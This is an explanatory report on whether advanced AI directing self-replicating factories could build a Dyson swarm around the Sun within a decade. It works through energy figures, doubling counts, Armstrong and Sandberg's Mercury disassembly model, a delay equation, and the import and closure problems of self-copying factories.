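# Could advanced AI and self-replicating robots build a Dyson swarm within a decade?

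## What a Dyson swarm is, and what the decade claim says

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and together capture a large share of its light. Each collector might be a mirror, a solar cell or a heat engine, with its supports. Nobody has built one, and for decades mostly science fiction writers and astronomers looking for other civilisations wrote about them. Some writers on artificial intelligence now expect a swarm around the Sun soon. They argue that superhuman AI (AI that exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including research and engineering) would direct factories that build more factories, and that the growing stock of machines could capture a tenth or more of the Sun's output within years.

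### The Sun's output and human power use

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Jack Smith, 2021), an undergraduate paper from the University of Edinburgh, derives 3.85 × 10^26 from the Sun's size and surface temperature of 5,778 kelvin. It compares this with the world's energy consumption in 2019, which was 584 exajoules, or an average of 18.5 trillion watts. If we round present use up to 20 trillion watts, the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. One second of the Sun's full output would supply the world at the 2019 rate for about 660,000 years.

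Almost all of this light misses the Earth. A square metre facing the Sun at our distance receives about 1,370 watts, and the Earth's disc has an area of 1.3 × 10^14 square metres, so the planet intercepts roughly 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A tenth of the Sun's output is about 200 million times more than perfect solar panels over every continent and ocean could collect, so collecting that much requires panels in space.

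### Dyson's proposal

The idea is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described it in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page report published in *Science* in June 1960. Dyson wanted to tell astronomers where to look for aliens. He reasoned that any civilisation we could detect would probably be millions of years old and would have grown until matter and energy limited its growth. For a civilisation in a system like ours, he took those limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the energy output of the Sun.

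He then gave calculations to show that this was "not absurd". Industry that grows by 1 percent a year expands by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would take about 10^37 joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two or three metres thick, with a mass of two tonnes per square metre. From outside, such a system would look like a dark object the size of a planetary orbit, with a temperature of 200 to 300 kelvin. It would glow in the far infrared, and Dyson asked astronomers to search for that glow.

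Dyson was careful about our own future, writing, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system". Like his example, the decade claim concerns the Sun, but it shortens his timescale from about 3,000 years to 10, so nearly everything new in it concerns speed.

### Rigid shells, orbiting swarms and statites

"Dyson sphere" now refers to any structure that captures most of a star's light, but many people picture a solid ball with a star inside. This is partly because Dyson described a "spherical shell" in his paper and gave its thickness. According to the reference site daviddarling.info, several readers wrote to *Science* to object that the stresses in a solid sphere would be intolerable. Dyson replied that he had meant a loose collection of more than 100,000 objects on independent orbits, in a zone about a million kilometres thick. Smith quotes him as saying that "a solid shell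 or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible". In a later interview for Web of Stories, Dyson blamed science fiction writers for taking his phrase "artificial biosphere" to mean a rigid object.

The shell fails for several reasons, the first being that no material is strong enough. The Sun's gravity pulls every part of a motionless shell inward, so the parts have to hold each other up, like the stones of a dome. Readers who annotated an online copy of Dyson's paper calculated the resulting stress as GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the density of the material and r the shell's radius. Making the shell thicker doesn't reduce the stress, because the added weight cancels the added support. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, they get about 2.4 × 10^12 newtons per square metre, while the limit is around 10^11 for a flawless material in which every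 chemical bond shares the load. Their figure implies a material about as dense as the Earth, but even at the density of water the stress would be about four times the limit. A thin shell would also buckle at a far lower stress than it would take to crush it. The textbook formula for a thin sphere under even pressure puts the buckling stress at about 0.6 times the material's stiffness times thickness over radius, which is some 12 newtons per square metre for a shell three metres thick and as stiff as diamond. Even an unbreakable shell would drift. A uniform hollow sphere and a star anywhere inside it exert no net gravitational pull on each other, so nothing would bring the shell back after a comet or asteroid nudged it, and it would eventually run into the star.

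*Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (Colin McInnes, 2025) qualifies the last of these points. McInnes found that, under certain conditions, a shell of negligible mass can sit in a stable position around the smaller of two large bodies that circle each other, so that a small displacement does not grow. This matters for people who search binary stars for alien structures. It does not help with a shell around the Sun, because the Sun is the larger body in any pairing with one of its planets. McInnes also states that he leaves aside the limits of materials, so the strength and buckling problems remain.

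A swarm avoids all of this because each collector follows its own orbit, and its motion keeps it from falling into the star without a supporting structure like the dome's stones. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) adds that operators can actively manage a swarm, and describes an early relative of the idea, a 1958 MIT proposal called Project Needles, or West Ford, for a ring of 480 million copper antennas around the Earth for military communications. More important for the decade claim, a swarm is useful from the first collector onwards. Smith describes a feedback loop in which the builders use part of the power from existing collectors to make more. A rigid shell can't be built this way because it cannot support itself until it is finished.

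A collector can also stay in place without orbiting if it is light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold it up against the Sun's gravity. Such a collector is called a statite. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so a sheet that balances at one distance from the Sun balances at any other, and it can hover over the Sun's poles as well as over its equator. The sheet must weigh very little per square metre, a limit discussed again when we consider material. Here, a swarm may consist of orbiting collectors, statites or both.

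### What a tenth of the Sun's output means

The term "Dyson swarm" covers projects of very different sizes. Smith's design has more than 5.5 billion satellites around Mars and would supply 18.35 trillion watts, the world's consumption in 2019, within fifty years of the start of construction. A swarm that captured a tenth of the Sun's output would supply about two trillion times as much power. Finding Smith's design believable therefore gives little reason to accept the AI writers' claim.

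The claim therefore needs a fixed target, which this report sets at intercepting a tenth of the Sun's output, about 3.8 × 10^25 watts. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, this would take 2.8 × 10^22 square metres of Sun-facing collector area, about 55 million times the surface area of the Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun would need less area.

Only part of the intercepted light becomes useful power. Suppose, for illustration, that the collectors turn a quarter of the light into electricity and that half of this electricity is lost on the way to its users. The swarm then intercepts 3.8 × 10^25 watts, generates 9.5 × 10^24 and delivers about 4.8 × 10^24. How much metal this power can refine, or how many calculations it can run, depends on the efficiency of the users' machines. Under these assumptions, users still receive over 200 billion times the power that humanity uses now, so the losses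 matter little once the swarm is finished. They matter much more during construction, when the delivered power sets how fast the builders can work.

### Who makes the claim, and when the clock starts

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, JS Denain and Anson Ho (2026) report that anyone who follows discussions of AI will run into some version of the claim that the world will have nanotechnology, Dyson swarms and spacecraft that approach the speed of light a few years after AI research is automated. Their essay appeared in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, though the views are their own. They quote the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as an example. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies radically faster than people could. "A year or two into this process", she writes, they will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed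 spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". The passage does not mention Dyson swarms, which Denain and Ho added to the list themselves, so it should not be read as Cotra's date for one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, challenged another poster's estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum that building a swarm would take 20 to 60 years. They were discussing *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines dismantle Mercury for material. Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod, pointed out that a colony of 10^9 kilograms, or a million tonnes, would have to grow by about 14 powers of ten to match Mercury's mass. If it doubled every month, he wrote, the disassembly "could take like 4 years". He added that this ignores constraints such as getting rid of heat, and suggested that using cold asteroids might avoid them.

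Kokotajlo counts four years from when a million tonnes of self-copying industry is already operating, while Cotra counts a year or two from when AI agents have not yet invented anything. "Within a decade" could be counted from either of these points or somewhere between, and its meaning depends on which is chosen. Three starting dates are worth distinguishing: the arrival of superhuman AI, the first self-replicating factory (a set of machines that can build a complete working copy of itself from raw material and energy), and the first such factory in space.

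Whether a swarm could be built "within a decade" can depend on when the decade starts. Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman AI takes five years to get a self-replicating factory working, that a factory first operates in space three years later, and that the industry there takes another six years to reach the one-tenth target. The swarm then arrives 14 years after the AI, nine years after the first factory and six years after the first factory in space. The forecast is wrong if the decade starts with the AI, but right if it starts with either factory. This report mainly counts from the arrival of superhuman AI, because that is the strictest starting point and the one the popular version of the claim implies.

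Optimistic estimates also tend to leave out the years before the first factory. In the same exchange, which the forum lists under *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, a commenter called David T objected that most of the required technology does not exist. He compared the gap between today's scattered research and an autonomous factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory, though he allowed that a coordinated effort larger than Apollo could close it faster. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research. But they see no engineering analysis of how hard a Dyson sphere would be to develop, even for a very large number of very capable workers, and they ask for one.

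### The argument as seven premises

Set out in full, the case for a swarm within a decade needs all of the following.

1. **Such factories can be made.** Superhuman AI can design a self-replicating factory, and build and debug it, in a small part of the ten years.
2. **They double fast enough.** The doubling time, in which the stock of machines or power doubles, is short and stays short while the industry grows. Between the power the world uses today and the one-tenth target lies a factor of about two trillion.
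3. **Material suffices.** The planets, moons or asteroids hold enough of the right elements, in places where machines can get at them, for collectors of a weight that somebody can actually manufacture.
4. **Heat can be shed.** Mining, refining and launching on this scale turn vast amounts of energy into heat, and the machines can radiate it away without cooking themselves.
5. **Delays in space are short.** Moving the first factories off the Earth, and moving material and collectors between orbits, does not eat up the decade.
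6. **The swarm can be operated.** The collectors stay out of each other's way, keep working and get their power to where somebody uses it.
7. **Someone builds it.** A government, a company or an AI system wants a swarm, wants it early, and nobody stops it.

These premises can fail in different ways. Known physics could refute the ones about material and heat, or limit how fast the work can go. The ones about the factories, their growth, the delays and running the swarm are doubtful mostly because nobody has done anything like this, but that does not make it impossible. The last premise is about what people or machines choose to do.

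In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) use a method they call exploratory engineering, which means working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be developed in future. They admit that compatibility with physics is much easier to establish than whether a technique could be developed. For the latter, they assume that people can eventually do anything that nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. On these assumptions, "sheer scale is not, in and of itself, an insurmountable obstacle", because machines that can make more machines could even dismantle a planet, given enough time and energy.

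Armstrong and Sandberg also answer the worry that a long chain of requirements is bound to break somewhere. They say most of their requirements have alternatives, so if one design fails another can replace it, and the construction as a whole is robust. This is a fair reply, and a good reason not to simply multiply seven doubtful probabilities together and conclude that success is very unlikely. But they assume that self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence become available at some point in the next few millennia, and on that timescale the delay from a failed design doesn't matter. In a ten-year plan, every switch to an alternative uses up part of the ten years, so the decade claim can't rely on all of that robustness. It needs designs that work early, or AI that finds replacements very fast.

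## The argument from exponential growth

Factories working at a steady rate would take far too long to build a Dyson swarm. In *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?* (2016), Anders Sandberg calculated that a factory making about two million square metres of solar panels a year would need 140 million billion years to surround the Sun at the Earth's distance. A million such factories would need 140 billion years, about ten times the age of the universe.

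The argument for a decade avoids this problem by assuming factories that use part of their output to build more factories. Annual output then grows with the number of factories. The construction time depends on how many times the industry has to double and how long each doubling takes.

### Counting the doublings

The one-tenth target is about 1.9 trillion times the power the world uses now. Reaching it takes about 41 doublings, since 40 doublings multiply a quantity by 1.1 trillion and 41 multiply it by 2.2 trillion. To finish in ten years, the industry has to double every 89 days. If superhuman AI spends the first five years inventing and building the factories, the industry then has to double every 45 days.

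These figures are for intercepted light, but even large losses barely change the number of doublings. If only an eighth of the light reaches users as power, as in the previous section's example, the finished swarm's output is 38 doublings above today's power instead of 41.

Dyson relied on nearly the same number of doublings. His growth factor of 10^12 requires 40, and each takes about 70 years at 1 percent growth a year.

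*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the time to reach any level of power as t = k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to starting power. The paper starts from world energy production of 633 exajoules a year, or 20 trillion watts, and calculates k = 30.6 for the Sun's whole output. For a tenth of that output, k is 28.3. World energy use grew by 2.14 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate reaching a tenth of the Sun's output would take about 1,300 years. At 15 percent a year, the paper's figure for the recent growth of AI's electricity demand, it would still take 190 years. The abstract speaks of millennia collapsing into decades, but the paper's formula gives 204 years to reach the Sun's whole output at 15 percent growth. Reaching a tenth of it in ten years requires r = 2.83, which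 means the world's power supply would have to grow seventeenfold every year.

So no existing trend in energy use leads to a Dyson swarm in a decade, even if we assume that the rest of the economy catches up with its fastest-growing part. Building one that soon would require a new kind of industry with a much higher growth rate. The research group Forethought suggests in *The Industrial Explosion* that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, and Epoch AI's essay mentions a design by Damon Binder for a solar power system that could double in weeks. If those figures are right, 41 doublings would fit easily into ten years.

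The Earth can host only the first part of this growth. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula gives k = 9.1 for all the sunlight that strikes the planet, which is 13 doublings from today. An industry that doubles every 89 days would reach that level in a little over three years. Fusion could take it slightly further, but they calculate that at about 14 doublings the waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. At least 26 of the 41 doublings therefore have to happen in space, where no industry of this kind exists yet.

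### Why a bigger start saves so little time

We can also count doublings from the first solar collector in space, rather than from the world's present power supply. Suppose that collector covers one square kilometre. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. Capturing a tenth of the Sun's output at that distance takes 4.2 × 10^15 square kilometres of collector, so the area has to double about 52 times. A ten-year schedule allows 70 days per doubling.

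If the builders began with a thousand square kilometres instead of one, they would need 42 doublings instead of 52, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. At 70 days per doubling, this would save less than two years. Starting from one square kilometre but halving the doubling time to 35 days would save five years.

This helps the case for a swarm because nobody has to ship a vast industry to Mercury before growth can begin. A seed a thousand times smaller, with a thousand square metres of collector, needs only ten more doublings. But a government or company also can't make up for slow factories by spending more on the first shipment. If the doubling time is a year, even a seed a million times larger than one square kilometre leaves 32 years of growth.

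The same arithmetic means that most of the swarm is built near the end of the project. Ten doublings before the end, the swarm is only about a thousandth of its final size. On the ten-year schedule that starts from one square kilometre, this point comes about eight years in. Someone who judged the project then by the share of work completed would conclude that it had failed.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's model of Mercury

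In the best-known calculation of this kind, Armstrong and Sandberg consider taking Mercury apart. Machines on the planet use solar power to launch material into space, and other machines turn it into collectors. The collectors send power back to Mercury, where it is used to launch more material. Armstrong and Sandberg credit the approach to an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, and *Likely not even a microDyson*, another post on Sandberg's blog, also traces this feedback loop to him.

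In their design, half of Mercury's mass ends up as reflective surface at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Spread over the full sphere of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres, this gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. They call this thickness "ample", and much lighter collectors may be possible. The speed of the project depends on five assumptions:

1. The collectors have an overall efficiency of one third, after the losses in concentrating the light, converting it and beaming the power back to Mercury.
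2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the available energy goes into propelling material off the planet, for example with mass drivers (electromagnetic tracks that throw material into space without rocket fuel). The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing the material, or is lost. Lifting a kilogram to escape velocity takes about nine megajoules.
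4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in the correct orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg present the project as an automated version of something a major government could attempt today, namely a small mine on Mercury that sends material to a factory in orbit.

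None of the five assumptions covers the mining machines, mass drivers and orbital factories. The paper gives no time for building them and sets no limit on how much material each one can handle. In the first five years, the original square kilometre of panels delivers about 3 billion watts, enough to lift 33 kilograms of material per second. That adds up to some five million tonnes, and the model assumes that enough machinery is already in orbit to process all of it. The machinery then has to grow as fast as the power supply. Sandberg concedes in his 2016 post that the time a device needs to turn raw matter into something useful limits how much it can process. The model is therefore best read as a calculation of how fast a swarm could grow if energy and the five-year delay were the only constraints.

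### Why the five-year delay sets the pace

To check how much each constraint matters, we can calculate how long a collector takes to produce the energy used to make it. One square metre of collector has a mass of 3.92 kilograms, but only half of Mercury's material is usable, so the machines have to lift 7.84 kilograms to make it. Lifting takes nine megajoules per kilogram, which is a tenth of the total energy used, so the total is 90 megajoules per kilogram lifted, or about 706 megajoules per square metre of collector. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector intercepts about 9,000 watts and delivers a third of that, or 3,000 watts. It therefore produces 706 megajoules in about 2.7 days.

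If new collectors started work as soon as the energy for them had been used, the swarm would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2.7 days and cover the whole Sun in 104 days. Sandberg's 2016 post makes a similar calculation with different inputs. He takes material from the Earth, which has much stronger gravity, and assumes collectors that weigh one kilogram per square metre and yield 300 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Lifting and melting the material takes 40 megajoules per square metre, which a collector generates in 37 hours. Growing from a few hundred square metres to a complete shell takes 78 days.

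Energy thus accounts for a few months of the published 31 years. The rest comes from the five-year delay between lifting the material and receiving the first power from the finished collector. Here, "lag" means any such delay between spending energy or material on a new machine and getting its first output.

The lag makes the early growth jerky. For the first five years, the project has only its original square kilometre of panels. Then the first new collectors come into service, and by year ten there are about 670 square kilometres. Those collectors supply the energy to build the next batch, which brings the total to about 230,000 square kilometres in year 15 and 52 million in year 20. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same pattern, with power rising in five-year cycles that gradually smooth out into steady exponential growth.

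### The delay equation

The growth rate that the swarm settles into follows from one equation. Call the collector area at time t A(t), the lag L, and the rate at which a collector pays for new ones g. With a payback time of 2.7 days, g is about 134.5 per year, so a collector earns the energy for roughly 134 more like itself every year. The area that enters service today depends on how much power was available one lag ago, when machines lifted the material for it:

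A′(t) = g · A(t − L)

If the area grows exponentially at a rate r, then the area one lag ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−rL). Putting this into the equation gives

r = g · e^(−rL)

The unknown r appears on both sides, so the easiest way to solve it is to try values until the two sides match. For a lag of five years they match at r = 0.98 per year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 257 days. To find how long the project takes, let N be the final area divided by the starting area. Apart from small wobbles left over from the early cycles, the completion time is

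T = [ln N + ln(1 + rL)] / r

The second logarithm accounts for the slow start, when the first collectors are still on their way. Starting from one square kilometre, N is 4.2 × 10^15 to capture a tenth of the Sun's output and 4.2 × 10^16 to capture all of it.

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time to a tenth of the Sun's output | Time to all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.98 | 257 days | 38 years | 41 years |
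| 1 year | 3.6 | 70 days | 10.4 years | 11.0 years |
| 6 months | 6.2 | 41 days | 6.1 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 month | 21.8 | 12 days | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| None | 134.5 | 1.9 days | 98 days | 104 days |

The top row does not match the published figure. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years end when Mercury is gone, five years before the last collectors enter service. The table's model takes about 36 years to reach the same point, which is still more than four years longer than the published figure. The paper gives no equations for this part, so the cause of the remaining gap is uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg may have counted energy only for the half of the material that goes into collectors. This would double g, and the machines would then lift the last of that material after 31.5 years. In his 2016 post, Sandberg remembers the estimate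 as about 40 years and attributes it to "a pretty slow transport system".

Whichever figure is right, the lag matters far more than the energy. If engineers could make collectors with a tenth of the energy but still needed five years to put them to work, the full swarm would take about 29 years instead of 41. If they instead cut the lag from five years to six months and used the same energy per collector, it would take 6.4 years. Even if collectors were five thousand times lighter, and so took five thousand times less energy to launch, the swarm would still take about 16 years with a five-year lag.

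The energy required matters more when the lag is short. With a lag of one month, a tenfold increase in that energy raises the completion time from 1.8 years to 5.3. A two-year estimate therefore depends on the energy figures as well as the speed of construction. If a 40-year estimate understated the energy by a factor of ten, the swarm could still be finished within a lifetime.

According to the table, to grow from one square kilometre to the one-tenth target in ten years, the lag can be no longer than a little over 11 months. If the first five years go into inventing the machines and getting them to Mercury, the lag can be no longer than about four and a half months. In that time, the industry would have to mine and refine the material, make the collectors and get them working. The equation doesn't rule this out, but the schedule would leave very little time for repairs or redesign.

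### Does a tenth of the lag mean a tenth of the time?

People who cite the Mercury model often shorten its timescale proportionally. In one online discussion of the paper, a commenter remembered the five years as a doubling time. He reasoned that taking Mercury apart might take 3 years instead of 30 if the doubling time were six months, and only six months if it were one month.

But five years is the lag, which implies a doubling time of about eight and a half months. If the swarm really doubled only once every five years, covering the Sun would take 55 doublings, or about 276 years. The shortened estimate of three years has the same problem, since a true doubling time of six months gives 28 years and a lag of six months gives 6.4 years.

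Shortening the lag doesn't shorten the project in proportion, because a collector gathers less energy during a short lag than during a long one. With a five-year lag, it gathers enough to build about 670 others, and the full swarm is finished after eight lags. With a six-month lag, it gathers enough for 67, and the swarm takes 13 lags. With a one-month lag, it gathers enough for 11, and the swarm takes almost 22. For the project to run ten times faster, the lag would have to fall by a factor of ten and so would the energy payback time, from 2.7 days to six and a half hours. Faster factories alone can't do that, since the payback time depends on the sunlight and on the energy it takes to lift and process the material.

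Estimates can also overstate the time needed. The source notes to a video by the educational channel Kurzgesagt, which cite Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, count about 60 doublings from one square kilometre and conclude that "we could be done in a decade" if a collector takes a month to build. Sixty monthly doublings would take only five years, but even this treats the building time as the doubling time. With the Mercury model's energy figures, a lag of one month gives a doubling time of 12 days and a finished swarm in under two years.

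Kurzgesagt's reading could still be closer to the truth if machines were scarcer than energy. For example, if every factory took a month to build a copy of itself, the number of factories would double once a month, however much spare power the collectors supplied. The Mercury model leaves this possibility out because it does not include the number of factories. An industry grows only as fast as its slowest essential part, so the times in the table should be read as lower limits for the lags and energy requirements assumed.

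Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details of their model are not very important, since exponential growth will complete the swarm in a few cycles. That argument is enough for a plan measured in millennia, but whether a swarm could be built within a decade depends on how long each cycle lasts.

### How the growth could end

The claim requires exponential growth to last for about 41 doublings from the world's present power supply, or 52 from one square kilometre of collector. Exponential growth always ends eventually, which is the usual objection, but there are examples in nature of runs that long. Armstrong and Sandberg list the mass of the bacterium *E. coli* as 5 × 10^−16 kilograms. After 41 doublings, a single cell becomes about a gram of bacteria, which can happen in less than a day in a warm broth.

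The bacteria stop growing when they run out of food, though, and their food was already in the broth when they started. Sandberg did the same calculation for bacteria-sized replicators building a very light swarm and got 32 hours. He rejected this answer because replicators can't grow that fast without enough energy to lift matter out of a planet's gravity. He also estimated that building a swarm at the 2 percent growth rate of human economies would take 250 years, but this looks like a mistake. At that rate the economy takes about 50 years to grow by a factor of e, and his model needs about 50 such steps, so the answer should be around 2,500 years.

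A limit is fatal to the decade claim only if it stops the growth, or slows it badly, before the swarm reaches a tenth of the Sun's output. The Sun itself sets a limit that comes too late to matter. Once the collectors capture all of its light, power can't double again and work continues at a steady rate. This is why Sandberg expects the gas giants to take a few centuries, while any of the rocky planets would take not much longer than Mercury. Several other limits could arrive earlier:

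- The factories may be unable to make some of their own parts. The whole industry then grows only as fast as somebody can supply those parts from elsewhere.
- Machines may need longer than expected to mine, refine and assemble material. Adding power doesn't help if each machine is already working as fast as it can.
- Transport may lengthen the lag as the industry spreads out. Sandberg puts the natural time for moving something by the distance between the Earth and the Sun at about a year. In the table, a lag of one year is already slightly too long for a ten-year schedule.
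- The planet may get too hot. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of the Mercury model, estimates that the machinery would reach its heat limit about two decades into the project, before most of the mass has left.
- Usable material may run short.
- The collectors may get in each other's way. Armstrong and Sandberg note that placing them in good orbits is trivial at the start and more complicated once there are many of them.
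- The owners may stop investing. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that rising energy prices would make AI services less profitable and slow the building of new capacity. Sandberg thinks this matters less for self-replicating machines, which could carry on with little supervision once the first one works.

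## Machines that copy themselves, and the time needed to invent them

The growth calculations depend on a factory that can build another factory, and nobody has built one that starts from rock and sunlight. Programmers have written software that copies itself, and inventors have made simple mechanical devices that do so when somebody supplies the right parts, but building a Dyson swarm within a decade would require far more. There is good evidence that a self-replicating factory is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone, human or AI, could get one working within a few years.

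### What copying requires

The mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could copy itself by using a tape of instructions twice. The machine first follows the tape to build a new body. Then it copies the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a page, and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an objection some people have raised, that no machine could copy itself even in principle because its description of itself would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways as von Neumann's machine uses its tape. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) reviews his work at length.

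Von Neumann's machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and only has to find the right ones, but a factory on the Moon would have to make its parts from rock. The NASA engineers designed a lunar factory during a summer study in 1980, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe it more briefly. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. A chemical plant sorts the minerals with electric fields and extracts the elements with hydrofluoric acid. Casting machines and lasers turn metals and melted basalt into parts. Other robots fetch the parts from a warehouse, assemble and inspect them, and install the new machines at the factory's edge. A roof of solar cells supplies the power, and a central computer controls the work.

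The factory needs outside help with every copy unless it can mine, refine, make parts, assemble them, power itself and control itself. Freitas and Zachary estimate that the instructions describing the whole starting factory would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a phone.

### Closure, and what 1 percent of imports adds up to

A self-replicating factory's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply without imports. Freitas and Zachary distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. Matter closure means the factory can make every component of a copy from local material. Energy closure means it generates enough usable power to do the work, and information closure means it can direct the work without outside instructions. A fully closed factory still takes in soil and sunlight, but it needs no shipments or instructions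 from elsewhere.

A self-replicating factory has to be able to make every one of its own parts, down to the last screw, which is hard. If it can't make a part, the designers have to add a machine that can, and that machine's own parts may require further machines. Freitas and Zachary point out that this process ends only if each part on the parts list adds, on average, less than one new part. If 1,000 original parts add half a part each, and the additions do the same, the list ends at 2,000. If each adds 0.99 of a part, it ends at 100,000. The factory also has to make enough of every part, fast enough to keep up with the planned growth.

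The chemical elements cause similar trouble. Freitas and Zachary calculate how much soil a factory has to process for each kilogram of new factory as

R = O / (E × I)

where O is an element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the refinery recovers. Suppose an element makes up 1 percent of the factory but only 0.01 percent of the soil, and the refinery recovers 93 percent of it. Each kilogram of factory then takes about 108 kilograms of soil. The element with the highest R sets the total, because the refinery can extract the others from the same soil.

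The lunar design uses 18 elements and needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms. But in both cases, the first 90 percent of the mass takes no more than 14 kilograms of soil. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth, as "vitamins".

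This advice makes sense for a single lunar base, but not for an industry that has to double 40 times, because its imports double too. The table shows a factory that starts at 100 tonnes, imports 1 percent of its mass and doubles every 89 days, the pace a ten-year schedule requires.

| Doublings | Mass of the industry (tonnes) | Imports during the latest doubling (tonnes) | Imports per day (tonnes) |
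|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,000 | 512 | 6 |
| 20 | 105 million | 524,000 | 5,900 |
| 30 | 107 billion | 537 million | 6 million |
| 40 | 110 trillion | 550 billion | 6.2 billion |

Mikhail Shubov (2021) estimates in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* that the world's rockets launched 16,200 tonnes of payload between 1990 and 2010. By the 20th doubling, the factory needs to import that much every three days. By the 40th, its daily imports exceed 4 billion tonnes, Freitas and Zachary's figure for humanity's annual industrial output.

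If the supplier can't keep up, growth stops being exponential. With 99 percent closure, each tonne of imports supports only 100 tonnes of new factory, so a constant supply of imports gives linear growth. Raising closure to 99.99 percent cuts the imported share a hundredfold, but this allows fewer than seven extra doublings before the same supply runs short. Making the imports in a separate plant in space doesn't help, because that plant then has to double too.

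The imported share could be much lower than 1 percent if most of what the industry makes is metal foil for collectors. But it would still include the parts Freitas and Zachary list, microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Alex Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), puts the cost of a modern chip plant at around 10 billion dollars. Such a plant uses about 30 physical and chemical processes and a large stock of chemicals, and he calls these plants "totally infeasible as part of a self-replicating system". Bearings and instruments are also difficult, because the machines that make them to fine tolerances themselves need good bearings and accurate instruments.

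Ellery's verdict applies to a compact system. Earth's industry as a whole already makes all the machines it uses, including those in chip plants, so closure is possible at that size with billions of people helping. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Suppose it is 100 million tonnes. A 100-tonne seed would then need imports for its first 20 doublings, totalling about a million tonnes. After that it could make its own chips, and the last two rows of the table would not apply. So imports don't rule out a swarm, but the industry has to become fully closed well before the swarm is finished.

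### Four designs on paper

The NASA factory starts at 100 tonnes and, after a year of unpacking and setup, makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year. Freitas and Zachary chose 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed it, and partly because some of the chemical equipment doesn't work well if it is much smaller. They also call the one-year copying time a trial value. Their estimates of the power the factory needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, which gives an idea of how rough the design is. Another large gap is electronics, which they leave out of their description of the parts-making machines and refer to a separate feasibility study.

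They claim that output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten years, and 4 billion within 18. These figures assume that all the factories work together on each new one, so that a thousand factories finish the next in a thousandth of a year. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 2.7 a year. If each factory built its own copy instead, the number would only double each year, and after ten years, including the year of setup, 512 factories would produce about 51,000 tonnes a year. Even at the faster rate, 41 doublings would take 28 years.

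Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, had already described a much slower system. His probe lands about 500 tonnes of equipment on a moon of a giant planet in another solar system. Over 500 years, the 443-tonne seed in that equipment grows into a 346,000-tonne factory, which means its mass doubles every 52 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to build one new probe of 10.7 million tonnes, most of it fusion fuel.

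These centuries aren't evidence against the decade claim, because Freitas only wanted to show that a probe could copy itself, and he considered growth of 1.3 percent a year modest. His design is more useful as evidence about materials and wear. Two-thirds of the ore the factory mines is for molybdenum. For spare parts, he allows about 0.09 percent of the machinery's mass each year, a rate he takes from plans for an earlier starship. But elsewhere in the paper he says industrial factories last at most 30 years. If the seed wore out at that rate, it would lose over 3 percent of its machinery a year, more than it could build.

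Wear matters less in an industry that grows quickly. If the industry doubles every 89 days, half of its machines are less than three months old. Even if the average machine lasted only a year, the industry would have to build just 35 percent more machines to keep growing at the same rate.

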